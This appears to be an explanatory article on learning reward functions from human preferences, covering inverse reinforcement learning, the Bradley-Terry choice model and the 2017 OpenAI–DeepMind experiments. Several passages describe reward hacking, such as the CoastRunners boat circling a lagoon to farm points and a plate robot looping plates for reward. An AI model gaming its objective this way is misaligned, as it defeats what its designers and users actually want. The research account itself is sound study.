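# Learning reward functions from human preferences, and the limits of inferring values from choices

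## What a reward function is and why it is hard to write

Learning a reward function from human preferences is a way to train an artificial agent when nobody can write its goal as a formula. People watch samples of the agent's behaviour and say which they like better, a program works out a scoring rule (the reward function) that would explain their answers, and the agent practises until it scores well under that rule. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Researchers had tried versions of it on small problems since the late 2000s, and in 2017 a team from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind made it work on much harder ones.

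### Agents, policies and rewards

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the standard set-up in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. At each step, an agent in an environment takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and this rule may be partly random. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. Training adjusts the policy to make the sum of these numbers large.

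Suppose a robot has to clear three dirty plates from a table. It has 20 steps, and in each step it can carry one plate to the sink, carry one plate back to the table, or stand still. The designer's reward function gives 1 point each time the robot sets a plate down in the sink and 0 for anything else. A policy of carrying all three plates to the sink and then standing still earns 3 points, while a policy of standing still from the start earns 0. Training on this reward function would favour the first policy, as it should.

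In symbols, with *s* for the situation, *a* for the action and *r* for the reward function, training tries to raise the expected value of

*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γr*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*²*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

Here "expected" means averaged over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The plate example leaves it out and adds up the points.

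### The specification problem

A third policy for the plate robot is to carry one plate to the sink, carry it back to the table, and repeat. This earns 10 points in 20 steps, compared with 3 for clearing the table, but leaves three dirty plates on the table. Because training compares policies only by their total reward, it will select this policy over clearing the table. This is an example of the specification problem, which is that an agent can maximise a simple written goal without doing what the goal's author wanted.

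The designer can patch the rule, for instance by giving a point for every step at which the table is bare. But if the robot's arm can tip plates onto the floor, that may now be the quickest way to earn points. A penalty for broken plates would help if the robot could detect them. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind raised this last difficulty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for such a task has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it's not clear how to define "the egg is nicely scrambled" in terms of camera pixels and joint angles.

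The best-known real case is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for completing the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

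DeepMind (2020) classes the target points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes the final goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best, and here they did. It probably also matters that the game's designers wrote the scoring for humans, who already want to win a race, while the agent had only the score.

There is a mathematical reason to think careful design alone won't fix these problems. Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), call a stand-in reward function unhackable if raising its expected sum can never lower the expected sum of the true one. They proved that when the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly by chance, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for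 training. This is because a policy's expected sum depends linearly on how often the policy brings about each situation and action, so each reward function defines a direction of improvement. If two directions differ at all, some change of policy goes up along one and down along the other. A reward function is therefore not safe in general just because it is close to the true one. However, the theorem doesn't show that training will find the bad change, and when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

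Some goals are hard to write down simply because they combine several aims and nobody knows how to trade them off. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a driver weighs many things against each other but would struggle to say how much each one counts. The problem is harsher in medicine, where a reward function for choosing treatments must put a number on the patient's death. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, point out that any such number is fairly arbitrary, and that its effect on the best policy is hard to study except by trial and error.

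### Showing the agent what to do

People who can't state a goal may still be able to demonstrate it. OpenAI listed demonstrations first among the possible remedies for the CoastRunners failure, because most people who play the game try to finish the course, and an agent that copied them would too.

In imitation learning, the agent copies what a demonstrator did in each situation, without using a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the demonstrator's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave this problem its first formal treatment. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy, while the inverse problem starts with a policy, assumes it is a good one, and looks for the reward function it is good at maximising. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in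 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares this to revealed preference in economics, where people's choices are evidence of what they prefer.

In a common version of the procedure, the designer lists features of each situation, such as the speed of a car or whether it has hit a pedestrian, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program looks for weights under which the expert's demonstration scores higher than every policy the agent has produced so far. It then trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the policies the demonstration must outscore, and repeats until the agent does about as well as the expert.

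Inferring a reward function takes more work than copying actions, but the result may carry over to situations that the demonstration never covered, where copied actions give no guidance. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, an inherent weakness that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. For example, a person who clears the plates might want a bare table or a full sink. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the candidates, preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. The ambiguity does no harm for some purposes. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

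But both approaches need somebody who can do the task, and for many tasks nobody can. The 2017 paper's example is a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's, which no person could control well enough to demonstrate the task. Flying a simulated helicopter takes an expert pilot. In swarm robotics, where many simple robots must produce a pattern together, a person may recognise the right pattern without knowing what any single robot should do to produce it. Even when people can demonstrate a task, an agent that copies them closely will usually stay near their level, which is a problem if the goal is to do better.

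### Judging instead of showing

In all these cases, people can still tell good behaviour from bad when they see it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it unless the agent must also give an explanation.

The work before 2017 can be read as a series of attempts to require less of people. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues ranked the approaches by how much expertise they require. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires the most, since someone must attach a reward to every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning requires someone who can demonstrate a solution. Some systems require the person to correct or improve on what the agent did. The least demanding require the person only to say which of two demonstrations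 is better.

In *TAMER*, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone (2008) asked people for feedback that was simpler than a demonstration but didn't involve comparisons. People watched an agent play Tetris and signaled approval or disapproval of its moves. The program learned from these signals to predict how much approval any move would earn, and it played the move with the highest prediction. It didn't add up future approval, because Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who says "good" has already taken the longer-term consequences into account.

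The follow-up experiments are more informative because they included people who couldn't program. In Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained agents for Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two slopes to reach the top. The trainers used two keys, one for good and one for bad, and at least a quarter of them in each task couldn't program. A Tetris session took about 15 minutes after 10 minutes of practice, according to the instructions on Knox and Stone's supplemental site (2009). The Tetris agents learned faster than other programs but reached a lower peak. By the third game they cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but needed thousands of games to get there and showed no learning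 in the first hundred.

In Mountain Car, the car acted roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the program had to spread each key press over the car's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Both tasks were small by later standards, and each model was a simple weighted sum of a few features.

In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed learning from comparisons in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. An expert sees two short runs that begin from the same situation and says which is closer to the behaviour they have in mind. They tested the idea on four textbook control problems: Mountain Car, a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand, a pole balanced on a cart, and a bicycle. Most runs lasted ten or twenty steps, and the bicycle runs lasted a few seconds of riding. The choice of pairs mattered a great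 deal. In Mountain Car, it took more than 500 randomly chosen questions to match 50 well-chosen ones, because random pairs tended to look almost alike.

The "expert" that answered those questions was a program, not a person. It compared each run with a hand-designed target policy, adding some random error. This is a reasonable way to test whether the mathematics works, but it gives little evidence about whether people would give the kind of answers the mathematics assumes.

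The same caution applies to *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), which was written with swarm robotics in mind. The expert sees one complete demonstration at a time and says whether it beats the best one so far, which gives the program one bit of information. The program describes each demonstration by the share of time the agent spent in each of several situations, and fits a weighted sum of those shares to the rankings. On Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the policy sets the drug dose over twelve months, it took about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning reached that level sooner, after two rounds in the cancer problem and about seven in Mountain Car, but it started with an expert's demonstration. Here too a program produced the rankings, in the cancer problem by favouring whichever treatment left the smallest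 total of tumour size and toxicity.

By 2014 the group had begun to model human error. *Programming by Feedback* assumes that a person judges correctly when one demonstration is clearly better than the other, and that the answers become more random when the difference falls below some threshold. The program isn't given the threshold, so it allows for a range of values. The tasks were a grid of 25 squares, the pole on a cart, the bicycle, and Nao, a real humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall that learned simple movements such as raising a hand. The pole took two interactions, the bicycle about 15, and the grid 30, which is a lot for such a small grid.

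In the grid, the simulated user made more mistakes when the program assumed they were less competent than they really were. A program that underestimates its user learns slowly and keeps showing poor demonstrations, which are hard to tell apart, so the quality of people's answers depends partly on what they are shown.

By the mid-2010s, researchers had developed the idea on problems with only a few variables, mostly without human participants. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) kept the comparisons, shortened the demonstrations to clips of a second or two, and trained a neural network on the answers to serve as the reward function.

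### Answers, rewards, behaviour and values

When human judgements replace a written goal, it is easy to confuse a person's answers, reward functions, behaviour and values. Suppose a man compares two clips of the plate robot and picks the left one. That choice is his answer. A reward function that gives the left clip the larger sum would explain the answer, and so would countless others. His behaviour is what he does himself, such as often leaving the plates on his own kitchen table until morning. His values are what he wants, or would endorse if he thought about it, and he presumably doesn't want dirty plates there at breakfast. Whether "what he would endorse" refers to anything definite is disputed.

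Early work had already found that a person's feedback can differ from the goal it is meant to convey. Knox and Stone warned that a trainer's approval is not an exact replacement for a reward function. They expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so that the same move would earn praise early on and criticism later. Akrour and colleagues found that their program could not distinguish a user whose preferences are consistent with her goal from one whose preferences are only consistent with each other. For example, if the camera never shows the floor, the man may always prefer the clip in which the robot drops the plates out of view, and his answers would perfectly fit the wrong reward function.

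Behaviour is no more reliable a guide. The plates left on the table overnight might show that he doesn't mind them, or that he was tired. Skalse and Abate argue that fully explaining how people's preferences produce their behaviour would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, so any model simple enough to use will be wrong somewhere. An inferred reward function can be false and still useful if the machine only has to copy a skill, but if the machine is meant to pursue what a person actually values, the error becomes part of its goal.

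The next sections discuss the links between these four, starting with how a set of answers is used to learn a reward function and train an agent.

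## How comparisons become a reward function and a trained agent

The algorithm in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trains two neural networks side by side, the agent's policy and a reward model. The reward model takes an observation and an action and returns a number. No one provides the correct numbers, so the algorithm fits the reward model to a person's comparisons, adjusting it so that its numbers make those comparisons likely.

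### The training loop

At the start the policy is random, so the plate robot would mostly wave its arm about. The program records this, cuts out pairs of short clips and shows them to a person, who says which clip in each pair is better. These answers give the reward model a first, rough scoring rule. From then on, three processes run at once:

1. The agent acts. The reward model gives each step a score, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the sum of the scores larger.
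2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's latest behaviour and sends them to the person.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers it has collected.

These processes all run at the same time. The agent produces recordings for the person to judge, the person's answers update the reward model, and the agent trains on the updated reward model. The person has to keep judging clips because the agent keeps changing. Once the robot can carry a plate, it reaches situations that never came up while it was waving its arm, and the reward model's scores for those situations are guesses until someone has judged clips of them.

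Once the reward model supplies the scores, any reinforcement learning algorithm can in principle train the agent. The team chose policy gradient methods, which shift the policy directly towards actions that have earned more reward, because these methods work fairly well when the reward function changes during training. They used two such methods, advantage actor-critic for Atari video games and trust region policy optimization for simulated robots.

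The agent learns from a reward model because having a person score every step, though simpler, would take far too long. In the main example in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. The person spent less than an hour on these, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, with the reward model scoring the behavior the person didn't watch.

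*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. An agent can therefore fail because its reward model has the wrong goal, or because the agent is bad at reaching the right one. These failures can look the same from the outside. If a robot leaves the plates on the table, its reward model may give no points for putting them in the sink, or the robot may not have learned to grip.

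### What the person sees, and why

The person sees two clips side by side, each one to two seconds long, and has four possible answers: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, or can't tell. The contractors who did most of this work averaged three to five seconds per answer.

The people comparing clips were told to pick the one "in which better things happen", with a line or two explaining what counted as better in that task. For Atari games, they were asked to play the game for five minutes first, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. They were to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there, for instance whether it had more lives left.

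The last instruction deals with pairs of clips that start from different situations. Wilson and colleagues avoided such pairs by starting both runs from the same situation, so any difference between the runs came from the agent's behaviour. The 2017 team didn't assume that they could put the agent into any situation they liked, and their two clips almost never started from the same one. Suppose the left clip starts with two plates in the sink and the robot does nothing, while in the right clip the robot picks up its first plate. A person will pick the left clip if they judge the state of the table, but the right clip if they judge what the robot does.

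The team asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the simulated robots and for behaviours like the backflip, even though a score from 1 to 10 would seem to carry more information. People can compare two clips without a scale, but to score clips they have to keep the same scale in mind for hours. A clip that looked like a 7 when the robot could barely move may look like a 3 once it can walk.

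Comparisons also have a technical advantage over scores. The size of the rewards varied a lot in the robot tasks, and much of the training of a network that predicts a clip's exact total reward goes into getting these sizes right. Predicting which of two clips is preferred is a smoother problem. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores even when a program supplied perfectly accurate scores, so human inconsistency can't be the whole explanation. Neither was consistently better on the Atari games, but there the team had reduced the rewards so that in effect only their sign mattered, which removes the problem of scale.

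The length of the clips is a compromise between the person's time and the information in each answer. A single frame of the plate robot holding a plate over the sink doesn't show whether it is putting the plate in or taking it out. The team found that longer clips made each answer more helpful, but less helpful per frame. They found that people need some time to understand what they are looking at, however short the clip is. Beyond a certain length, the time to answer grows roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and the team tried to use the shortest clips in this range. The published version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that cutting clips below one to two seconds removed information but saved hardly any of the person's time in early experiments.

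Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole demonstrations, while the 2017 team used short clips. The 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but needed less than ten times as much human time, because each comparison was so short. Short clips also narrow down what an answer is about, since the reason a person prefers one five-minute run to another could lie anywhere in those five minutes.

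### From scores to a predicted choice

To learn from an answer such as "left is better", the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The 2017 algorithm assumes that the person is more likely to pick the clip with the larger sum of rewards, and that this probability grows with the difference between the sums. If it assumed instead that the person always picks the clip with the larger sum, a single contradiction in the person's answers would mean that no reward function fits. That rule would also treat small and large differences alike.

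This is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo about chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and Elo chess ratings are closely related to it. In its general form, each item *i* has a positive strength *π*ᵢ, and the probability that item *i* beats item *j* is *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). For example, an item twice as strong as another beats it with probability 2/3.

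For clips, the strength is the exponential of the summed reward. Write *σ*¹ and *σ*² for the two clips, and *σ*¹ ≻ *σ*² for "the person prefers the first". The predicted probability is then

*P̂*[*σ*¹ ≻ *σ*²] = exp(Σ *r̂*(*o*¹ₜ, *a*¹ₜ)) / [ exp(Σ *r̂*(*o*¹ₜ, *a*¹ₜ)) + exp(Σ *r̂*(*o*²ₜ, *a*²ₜ)) ]

Here *o*¹ₜ and *a*¹ₜ are the agent's observation and action at step *t* of the first clip, and *o*²ₜ and *a*²ₜ are those of the second. The reward model is *r̂*, where the hat marks an estimate, and Σ adds up its scores over all the steps of a clip. The function exp(*x*) is *e*ˣ, with *e* ≈ 2.718. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ stand for the two sums, the formula simplifies to

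*P̂*[*σ*¹ ≻ *σ*²] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)))

so only the lead, *R*₁ − *R*₂, matters. Equal sums give a probability of one half.

The exponential follows from the requirement that odds multiply. If people prefer clip A to clip B at odds of 3 to 1, and clip B to clip C at odds of 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C at odds of 6 to 1. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this requirement in 1955, and Hamilton and colleagues list it among the ways to derive the model. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so 1.10 for A over B plus 0.69 for B over C gives 1.79 for A over C. The logarithms add up this way for every set of clips only if each clip has a single score and the logarithm of the odds between two clips is the difference between their scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

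R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from his choice axiom, which implies that removing some options from a menu leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses a curve based on the normal distribution instead, but in practice the two models usually give very similar fits, so the exact shape of the curve makes little difference. This similarity does not show whether people's answers follow any rule of this kind.

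A chess player's rating can be estimated from many games, but a clip may come up only once, so nobody could estimate a separate rating for it. The reward model instead has to compute the rating from what is in the clip, which lets a few hundred answers provide information about millions of steps. An answer that raises the score of one clip in which a plate goes into the sink also raises the scores of other clips that look similar.

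The person doesn't say which moment decided their choice. Because the program adds up the step scores in each clip, training on that choice raises the scores of all the steps in the preferred clip equally and lowers all those in the other clip. Suppose the robot carries a plate in many clips but sets it down in the sink in only some of them, and those clips tend to win. Carrying appears in both winning and losing clips, so the changes to its score roughly cancel. Setting the plate down appears mostly in winning clips, so its score rises. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score individual moments, even though people judged only whole clips.

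The sum inside a clip has no discount factor, unlike the sum the agent maximises. The team noted that leaving it out means assuming the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens. That assumption is probably harmless for a clip of a second or two.

### Fitting the reward model to the answers

The program stores each answer as a triple (*σ*¹, *σ*², *μ*), where *σ*¹ and *σ*² are the two clips and *μ* is a pair of numbers, *μ*(1) and *μ*(2), that add up to 1. If the person picks the first clip, *μ*(1) = 1 and *μ*(2) = 0. If they pick the second, the values are swapped. If they call it a tie, both are one half. If they say they can't tell, the program doesn't store the comparison.

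The last two answers are easy to confuse but affect training differently. A tie is evidence that the two clips are about equally good, so training on it moves their predicted reward sums closer together. "Can't tell" means that the person didn't understand the clips, so it gives no evidence about the reward. Storing it as a tie would train the reward model to score confusing clips as equally good. The instructions asked contractors to use "can't tell" only when they were truly confused, presumably because each such answer takes several seconds and provides no evidence.

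Training then looks for the reward model with the smallest loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the stored answers. The algorithm uses the cross-entropy loss:

loss(*r̂*) = − Σ ( *μ*(1) log *P̂*[*σ*¹ ≻ *σ*²] + *μ*(2) log *P̂*[*σ*² ≻ *σ*¹] )

This time Σ sums over all the triples in the database, which the paper calls *D*, and log is the natural logarithm. When the person picks one clip, only one of the two terms remains, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. This loss is near 0 when the probability is near 1 and becomes very large as the probability approaches 0. Minimising the total loss finds the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable.

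Suppose the left-hand clip shows the robot setting a plate down in the sink, and the right-hand clip shows it holding a plate and standing still. The reward model's scores add up to 3 for the left-hand clip and 1 for the right-hand clip. Since *e*³ ≈ 20.09 and *e*¹ ≈ 2.72, the predicted probability that the person picks the left-hand clip is 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72) = 0.881. If they do pick it, the loss is −log 0.881 = 0.127. If they pick the right-hand clip, the loss is −log 0.119 = 2.127, almost 17 times as large, and training will reduce the gap between the two sums. If they call it a tie, the loss is the average of those two losses, 1.127, which training could bring down to 0.693 by making the sums equal.

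Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists know this formula as the binary logit model of choice. Developers also use the same formula and loss when training language models. A person compares two replies to the same request, and the reward model gives each reply one score, so there are no steps to add up. If the chosen reply scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is again 0.127.

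### Allowing for slips

The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes, but it assumes they become very rare when one clip is much better than the other. If one clip's total reward is 10 higher, the predicted chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 22,000. People who answer every few seconds for an hour press the wrong key more often than that. The 2017 team reasoned that people have a constant chance of making an error, however large the difference between the clips.

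They therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, with each clip equally likely. The other 90 percent follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, the probability that the person picks the left clip becomes

0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.843

The predicted probability now always stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The table gives the losses for the example and for a pair in which the left clip leads by 10.

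| Lead of the left clip | Person picks | Probability, plain model | Loss | Probability with 10% random answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | left | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.843 | 0.171 |
| 2 | right | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.157 | 1.850 |
| 10 | left | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.94996 | 0.051 |
| 10 | right | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 0.05004 | 2.995 |

The allowance changes little when the lead is 2. When the lead is 10, it cuts the loss from one wrong answer from 10 to 3. A larger lead would hardly increase that loss, because it can't exceed −log 0.05, which is 2.996. In the plain model, the loss would keep growing by 1 for every extra point of lead.

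The effect on training is bigger than the table suggests, because training adjusts the reward model according to the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss changes when the lead changes slightly. At a lead of 10, it takes about 22,000 correct answers to offset one slip in the plain model, but only 19 with the allowance.

A person may see that the left clip is far better and still press the wrong key 5 percent of the time. In the plain model, the lead in predicted reward that best fits these answers is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, no matter how large the real difference is. If the model includes a 10 percent chance that an answer is random, half of those random answers account for the 5 percent error rate, and the lead can grow.

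The correction accounts only for random mistakes, which are as likely to go one way as the other. If a contractor misunderstands a game and consistently picks the worse clip, the reward model will learn those mistakes like any other preference. Some later users have also done without the correction. The open-source library imitation implements it in one line of its *preference comparisons* code, but sets the assumed share of random answers to zero by default.

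### Three reward models, and which pairs to show

The algorithm trains three reward models, each on its own sample of the answers. Each sample is as large as the database, but the program draws it at random with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. The program rescales each model's outputs separately, so that a model that happens to produce large numbers doesn't dominate the average, and then averages them. The agent trains on this average, in which an odd score that one model learned from its particular sample counts for only a third.

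The three reward models also help choose which pairs of clips to show a person. For each pair it shows, the program draws about ten candidate pairs. Each model predicts which clip in a pair the person will prefer, and the program shows the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

Choosing the pairs on which the models disagree most is slightly different from choosing the pairs that look closest. Suppose three models put the chance that the left clip wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 both times. In the second pair, the models agree that the clips are evenly matched, which may be true, so an answer would probably add little. In the first pair, at least two of the models must be well off the mark, and an answer will help to show which. Models trained on different samples tend to disagree where there are few answers to learn from,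 so disagreement is a rough sign of sparse data.

Disagreement between the models is only a rough guide to which questions to ask, and the team called the method a crude approximation. In some tasks it gave worse results than choosing questions at random. One weakness is that it ignores whether the answer would affect what the agent does. For example, the models might disagree strongly about which of two ways of dropping a plate is worse, when a good robot would do neither. The team thought it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer, but left this to later work. The imitation library offers selection by disagreement as an option but picks pairs at random by default.

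### Overfitting, scale and timing

A neural network trained on a few hundred answers can easily memorise them. It would then predict those answers perfectly but give useless scores to everything else. The standard defence is regularisation, which makes it harder for the network to fit every detail. The team penalised large weights and, in some tasks, also used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step (half of it in the Atari games).

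It is hard to know how strong the penalty should be. For each reward model, the program keeps back about 37 percent of the answers and uses them only for checking. (Drawing with replacement leaves out about the same share, so these are presumably the answers missing from that model's sample.) The program then adjusts the penalty during training to keep the loss on these unseen answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A higher ratio is a sign of memorising, while a ratio very close to 1 suggests that the penalty is keeping the network from learning as much as it could.

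Next, the program normalises the reward by shifting the scores to average zero and scaling them to a fixed spread. The shift is necessary because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. Both clips in a pair have the same number of steps, so adding 5 points to every step adds the same amount to both sums and changes no prediction. Without normalisation, the level could drift during training. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it affects how large a step the reinforcement learning algorithm takes. For Atari, the team picked a spread that let them keep the settings they used when training on the real game score.

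A changing reward function can also leave the agent stuck because it stopped experimenting too early. Once a policy has settled on one way of behaving, it hardly ever tries another. If the reward model then changes, the agent may not discover that another way now scores better. In the robot tasks, the team added a small bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random. This bonus was the only setting of the reinforcement learning algorithms that they had to adjust.

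They also asked for more answers early in training than late. A quarter of the comparisons in the robot tasks, and 500 in each Atari game, came from clips of the untrained, random agent. In the Atari games, they then trained the reward model on these answers for 200 passes before the agent began to learn. Otherwise the agent would have started by maximising the output of an untrained network and might have learned bad habits it could never unlearn.

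After that, the rate of questions fell during training. In the Atari games it was roughly proportional to 5 / (*T* + 5), where *T* is the number of frames played so far, in millions. The rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. It never reached zero, because an improving agent keeps getting into new situations. For the same reason, the program trained the Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that many old judgements about beginners' mistakes didn't outweigh the new ones. With human contractors the schedule was only approximate, since they worked at uneven rates.

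### Removing clues about the goal

The last group of changes was to the tasks. The team wanted to know whether an agent could learn a goal from people's answers alone, but the standard versions of these tasks reveal part of the goal.

The least obvious clue is when an episode ends. In several of the robot tasks, an episode normally stops as soon as the robot falls over. A reward model that has learned nothing might give every step a score of 0.1. A robot that falls after 20 steps would then collect 2 points, while one that stays up for 200 steps would collect 20. The agent would learn to balance, and it would look as if the human answers had taught it to. If the score were −0.1 instead, the agent would learn to fall over as fast as possible.

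So the team removed all episode endings that depended on the agent's actions. In the robot tasks, they replaced them with a penalty in the hidden reward function, which the agent could learn about only through the comparisons. In the Atari games, the program still restarted the game when it was over, but the agent got no signal that it had lost a life or that the game had ended, so its input looked like one continuous game. Anyone who repeats the experiment can run into the same problem, and the imitation library stops with an error if episodes differ in length, unless the user overrides the check.

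The Atari screen shows the score, and a reward model could have learned to read it instead of learning what good play looks like, so the team covered the score with a black area in all seven games. They also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

The standard reward functions for the robot tasks subtract points when the robot's joints use a lot of force. The team had to remove this penalty because the force doesn't show in a video, so no comparison of clips could have taught the agent to avoid it.

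## What the 2017 experiments found

The team removed these clues and also hid each task's real reward function from the agent, but kept it to measure the agent's success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* covers eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games with hidden reward functions, as well as three new behaviours that no standard reward function describes.

### How the team set up the test

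Contractors who didn't know the algorithm gave most of the feedback. For each task they compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

The task descriptions were only a sentence or two long, but quite exact. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving the robot's centre to the right, and moving left was worse than standing still. If two clips were about equal on that, the contractors had to pick the one in which the centre was higher. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a red dot, staying at a medium distance from the dot for the whole clip was better than being near it for a while and far away for a while.

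The team compared the results with two alternatives. In the first, a program took the person's place. It used the real reward function to judge the clips, always picking the one with the larger sum of rewards and reporting a tie if the sums were equal. The second was ordinary training, in which the agent received the real reward at every step. The team hoped to come close to ordinary training with far less information, and didn't expect to beat it.

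The simulated judge helps to locate failures. If an agent does badly even with the judge's perfect answers, the problem is in the reward model or the reinforcement learning. If it does well with the simulated judge but badly with people, the problem is probably in the people's answers.

There is less evidence about human answers than about simulated ones. The team averaged five runs for each simulated result on the robots and three on Atari, but did only one run per task with human answers. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs, so a modest gap between human and simulated answers on a single task may be due to chance. One author answered the questions for Reacher and for Cheetah, a running robot, because time was short, and a contractor answering questions for Hopper didn't keep to the schedule, which made that robot's progress uneven.

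### Simulated robots

Five of the eight robot tasks reward moving to the right, with bodies that range from the one-legged Hopper to the four-legged Ant. The others are Reacher and two balancing tasks. The team included the simpler one, a single pole on a cart, because earlier research had used problems of about that difficulty. All the reward functions are short formulas of distances, positions and speeds.

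With 700 answers, the agents' average performance nearly matched that of ordinary training on all eight tasks, although training was less stable and varied more from run to run. Depending on the task, it took between one and about two human answers to match one simulated answer. At four seconds each, 700 answers take about 47 minutes.

With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward function. This is odd, because all the information in the simulated judge's answers comes from that function. The team suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, since the reward model gives positive scores to anything that usually comes just before a high reward. In the plate example, the real reward function gives a point only when a plate lands in the sink. A reward model might also give some credit for lowering a plate over the sink, because the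 plate nearly always lands there soon after, so an agent trained on the model would be rewarded a little earlier.

The published version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* adds two less interesting possibilities, that the scale of the rewards had changed and that the bonus for keeping the policy random had an effect. One conference reviewer called the result highly unexpected and wasn't satisfied with the shaping explanation. Another suspected that people judge how promising a situation is, and not just the reward collected in the clip. That might explain cases where human answers beat the real reward function, but not this result, because the simulated judge only added up rewards. The team ran no experiment to distinguish between the explanations.

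Human answers clearly beat simulated ones on Ant. Contractors judged the robots first on whether they stood upright or, failing that, on how high their centres were. Speed to the right counted only if both robots were upright or neither was. The real reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but the simulated judge added it to everything else, so it could rank a robot that tumbled quickly to the right above one that stood still. A contractor would pick the one that stood still, and a robot that can stand is in a better position to learn to walk.

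The contractors put standing first because they were instructed to, while the simulated judge's choices were based on a slightly different goal. The Ant result therefore partly compares two goals, and the better one was also a written rule, so the result is not clear evidence that human judgement is better than a formula.

### Atari games

The Atari games were harder. The reward model and the policy both had to learn from images, and the team collected 5,500 human comparisons per game instead of 700.

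The team misstated the number of simulated answers as 350, 700 or 1,400, the same as for the robots, but the results they discuss just afterwards include runs with 3,300. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by researchers from the same two laboratories, lists the 2017 scores at 3,300 and 5,500 answers. The follow-up replaced the actor-critic method with deep Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The table shows the scores of both methods when a simulated judge gave the answers. The follow-up has no results for Space Invaders.

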